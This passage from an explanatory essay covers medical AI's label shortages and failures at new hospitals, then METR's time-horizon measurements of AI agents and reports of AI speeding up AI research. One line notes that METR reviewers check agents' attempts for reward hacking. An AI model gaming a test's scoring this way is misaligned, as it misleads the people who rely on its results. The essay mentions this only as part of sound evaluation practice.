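Synthetic images have the same weakness as learned simulators of robots. A generator trained on 20 cases of a disease might show the disease in bodies of many shapes and sizes, but it can't reliably produce a form of the disease missing from those 20. To find out how many real labels the synthetic images replace, researchers would have to train one network with them and others with increasing numbers of real cases, then test all of them on real patients from another hospital.

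### Common findings, rare diseases and slow outcomes

For common findings, a shortage of labels no longer seems to be the main obstacle. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared an algorithm with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening program, using grades agreed on by a panel of specialists as the reference. The algorithm caught 97% of referable cases and the graders 74%, though its specificity was slightly lower, at 96% against 98%. Developers can also manage with fewer labels than Gulshan and colleagues had. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* reports an AUC of 0.99 after training on images of 16,247 eyes, although the researchers tested the system only on their own study's data.

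Rare diseases are harder because the cases themselves are scarce. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a network needs 17,000 examples, the number of referable images at which Gulshan and colleagues' curve levelled off. Random screening would have to cover 170 million people. If pre-training cut the number of examples needed by 90%, screening would still have to cover 17 million. Specialist hospitals see such patients more often, but pooling their cases means dealing with restrictions on sharing data.

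Researchers also need rare cases to test a model, however well it was pre-trained. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, they need about 140 confirmed cases, even if the model was trained without labels. Tiu and colleagues reported PadChest results only for the 57 findings with more than 50 examples among 39,053 X-rays. Even among these, CheXzero's AUC was below 0.7 for 19 findings.

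Hiring more experts hardly helps when a label depends on an outcome that takes years. Zhou and colleagues wanted to predict when patients with wet macular degeneration, in which leaking blood vessels damage central vision, would develop it in their second eye. Of the 186,651 patients in the hospital and eye-clinic records, 6,504 had the disease in at least one eye, but only 819 had a retinal image from the year before it developed in the second eye.

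Hou and colleagues trained RETFound to predict heart disease and stroke from retinal photographs taken at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, then tested it on UK Biobank, a separate research collection. The labels came from hospital records, so no specialist had to grade the images for these outcomes.

| Outcome within three years | AUC at Moorfields | AUC on UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.796 | 0.674 |
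| Heart attack | 0.732 | 0.594 |
| Stroke | 0.754 | 0.586 |

These results are poor, but a shortage of labels may not be the reason. RETFound did about as well at Moorfields with 10% of the labels as with all of them, so more labels of the same kind would probably add little. The photographs may contain limited information about the heart, or patients from one hospital may be too similar. This also isn't clearly a stall, because doctors don't normally predict heart attacks from eye photographs and there is no top human performance to compare with.

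The delay matters most when something changes. If hospitals introduced a new kind of scanner today, they would have no three-year outcomes for its images until 2029, even if they used it on every patient.

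## How medical AI performs at other hospitals

A medical model can be accurate at the hospital that supplied its training data but unreliable at another. Researchers usually suspect distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on. They check for it by external validation, testing the model on patients from an institution that supplied none of the training data. In a test of this kind on UK Biobank, RETFound's predictions of heart disease were weak.

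### A network that could recognize the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The table gives the AUC of each network on patients whose X-rays were not used to train it.

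| Training data | NIH patients | Mount Sinai patients | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on data from both hospitals looked excellent when tested on a mixture of their patients. But on either hospital's patients alone, it did about as well as a network trained only on that hospital's data.

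Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one therefore scores well using only the hospital each X-ray came from. Its AUC is the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without. In about 73% of such pairs, the X-ray with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly. In another 25%, both come from the same hospital, and the rule is right half the time. That gives an AUC of about 0.73 + 0.125, or 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

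A network can easily learn to identify the hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained one that named the correct hospital for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. The clues it used included the markers that distinguish the patient's left from right.

Zech and colleagues then selected groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% had pneumonia overall. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from the training hospitals. When pneumonia was much more common at one, the network's score rose on new patients from the training hospitals but not in Indiana. Because the groups differed only in where the sick patients came from, this is good evidence that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia.

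The evidence for a general loss of accuracy is weaker. Results at outside hospitals were significantly worse in three of five comparisons. The other two were tests in Indiana, where only 39 X-rays showed pneumonia, so even a sizeable loss could have gone undetected.

### How the differences mislead a model

During training, a model learns to use any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not the pattern is related to the disease. Equipment, patients and practices vary between hospitals, and each can create such a pattern.

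| Difference | What a model can learn | Why it fails elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Images from the portable machine usually show illness, because staff use it for patients who can't leave their beds | Another hospital uses portable machines for most patients |
| Patient mix | Children's chests are healthy, because the healthy examples came from children | Every patient is an adult |
| Prevalence | Images with one hospital's markings usually show disease | The new hospital has different markings |
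| Treatment habits | Patients on antibiotics probably have a serious infection | Doctors prescribe antibiotics earlier, later or for other reasons |

In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed models that diagnosed COVID-19 or predicted its course from chest images. They found 2,212 papers from the first nine months of 2020, of which 61 met their standards for detailed review. They judged none of the 61 models to be of potential clinical use. Several used children as the comparison group, so a network could do well by telling children from adults.

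Reported accuracies for the X-ray models in the review ranged from 88% to 99%, but only 13 of the 61 papers described an external validation, and one of those validations inadvertently used data the model had trained on. Scarce data was part of the problem, as more than half of the diagnostic models whose data Roberts and colleagues could count had fewer than 2,000 examples. Many developers relied on public collections to which anyone could contribute images. A shortage of examples can lead developers to combine data from very different sources, which makes misleading clues more likely.

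Shift also occurs within a single institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) tested a COVID-19 X-ray model on two sets of patients from the same institution. The model's AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second, which covered a period ending almost a year later.

### The color of a tissue slide

Pathologists stain tissue before they examine it, and laboratories differ in their stains and scanners. Camelyon17, a collection of breast-cancer tissue images from several hospitals, lets researchers measure how these differences affect a model's performance. The task is to detect whether a small patch of tissue contains any tumor.

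In *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts, a standard network correctly classified 93.2% of patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% from a new one. Three training methods meant to make networks more robust did no better on patches from the new hospital, with accuracies between 59.5% and 68.4%.

The new hospital's images might simply have been harder to classify. *WILDS* recommends checking this by training a second model partly on data from the new place, but didn't do so for Camelyon17. *WILDS* also chose its datasets because models did badly on them, so the drop isn't typical of all medical data.

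*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) makes the first objection less likely to be right. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The new hospital's images can't have been much harder if some models did equally well on them. Developers also couldn't have told from accuracy at the training hospitals which models would fail at the new one.

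Larger models have the same weakness. Pathology foundation models learn from large collections of slides and turn each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar numbers. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) compared ten of these models. In nine of them, an image's closest matches depended more on which medical center it came from than on the type of cancer.

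*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarizes a later comparison of 20 models, which scored from 0.463 to 0.877 on robustness. None was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69), although they may have differed in other ways too. Correcting for the stain and for differences between centers didn't eliminate the drops in performance.

There has been progress since then. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes PathoROB, a benchmark covering 34 medical centers. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised the PathoROB robustness scores of every model tested, generally towards 0.9, with only a small loss of information about tissue type. These scores describe how a model arranges images, so hospitals still need to check how often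 it makes the right diagnosis.

### Two versions of a sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a model that warns of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalizations in Michigan. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUC of 0.63, while Epic's documents gave 0.76 to 0.83. The model caught a third of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

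Some of this gap came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. One of the researchers said in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise. But results varied widely elsewhere too, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in the external validations cited in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

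The first version of Epic's model used the same formula at every hospital and included antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model partly predicted what doctors already believed. The second version, from 2022, addressed this problem and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it.

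In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the sepsis model on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. They compared the health systems at whatever alert threshold caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Score that triggers an alert | Correct alerts | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department |
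|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 38.9% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 44.2% |
| Emory, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 71.5% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 60.3% |

Epic's new version did better than the old one at all four systems. But each system had first adjusted it to local patients, so the results don't show how well it would work without adjustment. Epic also changed the type of model, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from local data.

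The remaining variation has several possible causes. One is that the task may be harder at some hospitals, which could lower performance even if the model transfers well. The model did better where more patients already had sepsis when they arrived, and earlier research suggests that these cases are easier to predict than those that develop during a hospital stay.

Prevalence matters even when a model is equally good at separating sick from healthy patients. If a share *p* of patients has sepsis, and a model flags a share *s* of them and a share *f* of everyone else, the share of correct alerts is

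sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

In Oregon, the model flagged 60% of cases with sepsis and 12% of cases without it. Since 6.4% of cases had sepsis, about 25% of alerts were correct. At MetroHealth, where the sepsis rate was 1.8%, only 8% of alerts would be correct for a model that flagged the same shares of cases with and without sepsis.

A hospital also can't safely copy another's alert threshold. Michigan had to set its threshold at a score of 14 to catch 60% of cases, and it would have missed more cases at Emory's threshold of 37.

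### Blurred photographs in Thai clinics

Google's retinopathy system ran into a different problem. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), researchers observed and interviewed nurses who used the system in eleven clinics in Thailand. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the country had about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million patients, and a specialist's reading could take ten weeks. The system was meant to provide a reading in ten minutes.

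The system had been trained on high-quality photographs and did not assess poor ones. Nurses often had to take photographs quickly in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of them. Patients whose images were rejected then had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day.

Degrave and colleagues' fusion controller learned to avoid conditions that its simulator represented badly. The retinopathy system's quality check similarly rejected poor photographs, but clinics can't avoid taking them as easily, and patients were worse off as a result.

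A later Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, included 7,651 patients and reported 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease in ordinary use. But Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review, reports that 8% to 39% of images in Thailand were rejected. In another retinal screening study, which MDedge reported, 42.5% of photographs from primary care were too poor to grade, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics. The specialist clinics had a trained photographer, while medical assistants took the pictures in primary care. Training staff to take the photographs may help primary care clinics more than collecting millions of additional labels.

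### Hospitals compared with simulators

A medical model used at a new hospital, like a robot trained in a simulator, works under conditions that differ from those it was trained in. Differences in stains, scanners and photo blur resemble the perception gap in robotics, because they change how the same underlying condition looks in an image. Differences in patients and treatment are closer to the dynamics gap, because they change what is likely to happen next.

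The remedies also resemble those for the sim-to-real gap. Training a pathology model to ignore differences in stains and scanners has the same purpose as randomizing colors in a simulator. Adjusting the sepsis model to a hospital's past patients is like measuring a robot and setting the simulator to match it. More data from the original hospital may not help much, because a network can learn the same misleading clue more thoroughly.

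Hospital data comes from real patients, so it contains none of the false physics that a robot can learn to exploit in simulation. A diagnosis from one X-ray is also a single prediction, whereas a robot's early mistake can lead to more mistakes.

Medical AI differs most from robotics in how slowly people notice its failures. Everyone can see a robot drop a glass, but a missed tumor can go unnoticed until a specialist rereads the scan or the patient falls ill. Distribution shift therefore causes errors that hospitals are slow to discover. A hospital may have thousands of its own images but lack the labels needed to test a model on them.

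### Keeping the records and sharing the model

Training a model on many hospitals' records would make it less dependent on any one hospital, but hospitals have good reasons not to pool their data. Privacy laws restrict transfers, and patients may have consented only to certain uses. Records are also commercially valuable, so a hospital or software company may not want to give them away.

Even the records that hospitals are willing to share may be labelled differently. In Zech and colleagues' data, people labelled the Indiana X-rays after reading the reports. The NIH labels came from software with handwritten rules, and the Mount Sinai labels came from a program trained on a few hundred reports. Some of the differences between hospitals could therefore come from the labelling. The four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study shared no patient data. Each ran the analysis separately, and the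 researchers combined the results.

Federated learning applies the same idea to training:

1. A central computer sends every hospital a copy of the same network.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients.
3. The hospitals send back the network's changed parameters and keep the records.
4. The central computer averages the parameters and sends out the new network for another round.

The usual average gives more weight to hospitals with more data:

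w = (n₁/n)w₁ + (n₂/n)w₂ + …

Here *w₁* is a parameter from the first hospital, *n₁* is that hospital's number of examples, and *n* is the total. Suppose three hospitals with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 scans return values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 for the same parameter. The weighted average is 0.29, which is close to the values from the two larger hospitals but far from the value from the smallest. A hospital with unusual patients may therefore gain little unless it adjusts the shared network afterwards.

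Federated learning is meant to match training on pooled records, so experiments with pooled records give a rough idea of what it can achieve. In one *WILDS* task, a network classified microscope images of cells from new laboratory experiments. Replacing some of its training data with images from those experiments raised accuracy from 29.9% to 39.8%. Zech and colleagues' network trained on data from two hospitals had a higher AUC in Indiana than the networks trained on either hospital alone, but Indiana had so few pneumonia cases that the difference could be due to chance. Pooling made little difference at the two training hospitals.

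The method also leaves several problems unsolved. A federated network can in principle learn to recognize hospitals with many sick patients, as Zech and colleagues' network could. The participants still have to agree on what counts as sepsis or pneumonia. People may be able to infer something about patients from the shared parameters, so hospitals may need extra privacy protections, which can reduce accuracy. Hospitals also have to wait just as long to learn patients' outcomes.

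### The Swedish mammography trial

Medical AI can perform well when a large public program provides comparable images and years of follow-up, as in breast screening. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's national program to screening with or without AI. The trial's software had been developed on more than 200,000 mammograms, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

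Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports on a trial that compared AI-supported screening with the normal practice of having two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, the software scored scans from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

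Some cancers that screening finds might never have caused harm, so finding more isn't necessarily a benefit. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) give the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

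| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI support caught a larger share of cancers without more false alarms. This is stronger evidence than most external validations, because random assignment made the two groups comparable and the researchers counted cancers that screening had missed. But the trial tested radiologists working with the software, so it can't show how well the software would do alone. It also doesn't show that the software would work as well in a country with different equipment and patients.

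Some headlines overstated the trial's results. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* presents the difference between the two rates as an established reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20% as "non-inferior", so the trial met its goal but didn't prove that AI support prevents interval cancers.

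The uncertainty is large because interval cancers are rare. The rates imply about 82 cases in one group and 93 in the other. The comparison was published almost five years after the first enrolment. A trial would need about 1.2 million women, eleven times as many as MASAI enrolled, to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

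## Long software and research tasks: the measured record

The Swedish screening trial took years because researchers had to wait for cancers to develop. A software project that takes a person several days is long because it involves a lot of work. An AI agent (a language model that can run programs and use other tools by itself) may do that work faster than a person, and it gets error messages and test results along the way.

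If tasks that take people days gave feedback as slowly as physical work does, progress should have slowed as AI systems took on longer tasks. The best record for checking this comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it works:

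1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays professionals to do them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious attempts for reward hacking.
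4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50%.

One can write the curve as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the 80% time horizon is a quarter of the 50% one.

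The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task.

### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

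The Claude models in the table are from Anthropic, and the others are from OpenAI. METR published the values for models up to Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026, when it enlarged its collection of tasks. Two months later, it corrected a mistake in its analysis, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
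| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Added to the record in May 2026 | At least 16 hours | |

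This record is the main evidence against the idea that longer tasks slow AI progress, because progress sped up as the tasks went from minutes to hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of the original paper, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months over six years. With a larger set of tasks, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

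METR calls time horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that the newest models fail. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a person takes, at which the model fails half the time. Estimating it requires many tasks both shorter and longer than that length. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could hardly put an upper limit on its time horizon. That makes it impossible to tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real.

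Cotra, who wrote the 2020 forecast based on horizon length, now works at METR and has the same doubts about exact values. But in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that progress had been faster than expected. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR's estimate for the best model had reached half of that.

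METR released a harder set of tests in November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, though models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

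### How reliable the trend is

Outside researchers have checked whether the trend depends on METR's choices. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticizes METR's measurements of how long tasks take people for coming from a very small and biased group. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with several different treatments of those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. The horizons themselves changed more. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

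An error that grows with task length could change the slope. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the times for easy tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this because METR hasn't released the necessary data.

Task length in minutes may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that 2-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o's time horizon was about 6 minutes in 2024, and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, reached about 40 minutes that December. Some of the acceleration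 since 2024 may therefore come from models passing through this easier range, but that can't explain the later rise from one hour to more than five.

### Why longer tasks haven't slowed progress

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered a prize for the best explanation of this record. Ord's figures suggest training should become less efficient as tasks get longer.

Goedecke, in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, suggests three answers. The first is that laboratories may get far more training out of the same computing by fixing mistakes in their training software. Goedecke mentions a story that an early GPT-4 training run added up many small values in a number format that was too coarse, which can badly distort the total. If such software contains many errors like this, fixing them could outweigh the extra computing that long tasks need. This is plausible, but nobody outside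 the laboratories can check how much computing was wasted.

Goedecke also thinks people are bad at judging the progress of systems about as capable as themselves, so progress may have slowed without anyone noticing. This is a fair objection to general impressions of AI models, but it applies less to METR's record, because a program scored the tasks and the scores kept rising.

The third answer concerns traits other than intelligence, such as persistence. In an Apple experiment, models failed at long versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a disk-moving puzzle. Goedecke says the models worked out that the solution would take hundreds of steps and did not attempt it, although they could easily have written a program to carry out the steps. If giving up early is a major reason models fail at long tasks, training them to persist could improve their performance on all such tasks. They would need only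 enough long attempts to learn persistence, and could learn their other skills on short tasks. Cotra's simulated creature similarly learned to control its body from quick feedback and needed slow feedback only to learn the direction.

This third explanation seems the most promising because it accounts for sudden improvements. Goedecke dates one to October 2025, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic became much better at finishing complicated tasks. Still, the explanation is his personal theory, and he offers no experiment that varied persistence alone.

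*METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster growth in horizons to a rapid increase in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning initially took a small share of the laboratories' computing budgets, so they could increase it very quickly. Horizons grew about tenfold a year during this period, compared with about threefold before 2024. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share, spending on it can grow only as fast as the whole budget, so the essay predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027. On this view, long tasks do take a lot of computing to learn, and developers have been paying for it. The forecast can be checked in principle, but METR's older tasks became too easy at about the time the slowdown should have begun.

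None of these explanations would apply to a drug trial, where the delay comes from the patients.

### What the tests leave out

A METR researcher who helped write the original paper points out, in a list of the method's limitations, that its tasks are the kind AI companies can train on. Models may therefore do better on METR's tests than on the work the tests are supposed to represent. So the record shows that a task's length doesn't stop progress when scoring is automatic, but it can't show what happens without automatic scoring.

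METR lists several other differences between its tasks and ordinary work. The agents don't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, they rarely have to economize on a limited resource, and a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt. The last difference matters because, as in Ross and colleagues' theory, errors do much less damage when a learner can recover from them.

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure these differences. They scored their longer tasks for "messiness" by counting how many of 16 features of real work each one had, such as limited resources or the possibility of an irreversible mistake. The average was 3.2. By the same count, writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Agents did worse on the messier tasks. The collection contains nothing as messy as writing a research paper, so METR's curve doesn't show how well an agent would write one.

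Automatic scoring also misses problems. Software tests check whether a program behaves correctly in the cases somebody thought to test. Project maintainers, who decide whether to accept new code, also need it to be readable, documented and consistent with the existing code. METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic scores. Training only on the tests doesn't reward a model for meeting the maintainers' other requirements.

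Human working time isn't always a good guide to how difficult a task is for a model. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relationship between how much a job paid and how often a model completed it. Pay should roughly follow the hours a job takes, and METR's researcher doesn't know why it didn't predict success.

### Research with and without a target

Some research tasks have a clear numerical target, while others have results that even experts may disagree about. Comparing AI performance on the two kinds gives a rough idea of how far progress on automatically scored tasks carries over to the others.

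METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* describes an early test with targets, in which 61 machine-learning experts made 71 attempts at seven research problems. The AI agents used o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. All the agents beat the people when given two hours per problem, but the people gained more from extra time and eventually overtook them.

METR sometimes let an agent make several attempts and kept the best score. An agent with a 10% chance of finding a good solution in each attempt has a 65% chance of finding at least one in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). This works well if a program can pick out the best result, but if a researcher has to read all ten carefully, that takes up most of the time saved.

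Two of METR's November 2026 tests had no such target. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged whether the designs would be useful. Newsroom America reports that none would be. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These comparisons fit the hypothesis, but slow feedback isn't the only difference between the two kinds of task. METR's researchers know which tests they already have and what they want to learn next, and a model may lack that background. Someone could separate the two explanations by giving the models all the researchers' notes and seeing whether the models' designs improved.

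### OpenAI's measurements of its own research

OpenAI has published self-reported figures on how its researchers use agents in their daily work, which is closer to messy research than a benchmark is. According to its November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, estimated success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

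Success varied widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's update with figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories may overlap.

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
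| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

This ranking doesn't follow the speed of feedback. Agents did worst at writing code for running models, even though a program can easily check whether the output is right and measure how fast it arrives. They did much better at communication, where written explanations are hard to score automatically. The most likely reason is that the tasks differ in difficulty, since watching a training run for errors usually takes less skill than writing fast, complicated software. But if feedback speed were the strongest influence on success, we would expect the ranking to show some sign of it.

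The figures also depend on which tasks researchers delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in these tasks may explain some of the improvement. Success rises without a better model if people learn which jobs agents do badly and stop delegating them, but the figures understate the improvement if people start giving agents harder jobs.

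A task can also count as a success when a person helped the agent. In OpenAI's earlier post *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI also used an AI agent to classify the outcomes and left out uncertain ones, which may be the messiest.

### Naam's reading of the same figures

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam says he thinks these data show that the well-known charts are badly misleading. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Forecasts that extend METR's trend put this 80% horizon at about nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure. Naam also finds that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts imply.

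Part of the gap arises because the people METR used for comparison had never seen the task before, while an OpenAI researcher usually knows the code. Naam mentions that an expert in the relevant field might work up to ten times as fast. Even a full tenfold adjustment would leave a gap of more than threefold.

A rough calculation suggests how Naam's slow growth can be true even though success rates at least doubled in seven months. It fits METR's type of curve to OpenAI's published rates, treating the two ranges as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

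| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to METR's pace, while the 80% horizon barely changes. Agents got much better at long tasks, which flattened the curve, and a flatter curve implies more failures on short tasks. Naam's own figure includes a correction for ambiguous or impossible requests, so the close match at 16 minutes is partly luck.

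The 80% values in this table are weak evidence because they come from extending the curve far below the shortest tasks used to fit it. METR's researcher warns of this problem in METR's own results, where improvement on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. Broken requests are another problem, because even a perfect agent could complete at most 80% of requests if a fifth were impossible.

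Naam's claims about the level of performance are better supported than those about its growth. OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of the tasks that took a few hours, although forecasts based on benchmarks suggest that agents reliably do a day's work. A researcher who has to check every result gains less from an agent that fails this often than its time horizon suggests.

### A redacted report on Anthropic

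The evidence from Anthropic is harder to judge. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company examining internal data. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, they estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the company's use of its own AI in research.

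Anthropic supplied the test scores behind this estimate. It also cut most of the evidence METR found most convincing from the public version. The company called that evidence proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

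METR's estimate, even if it is right, covers only progress on well-specified tests. A company whose models improve twice as fast on problems that a program can score may not find good research ideas twice as fast. Still, the estimate suggests that automating the parts of research with fast feedback can considerably speed up the whole process, at least in fields where experiments run on computers.

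### Coding, waiting and deciding

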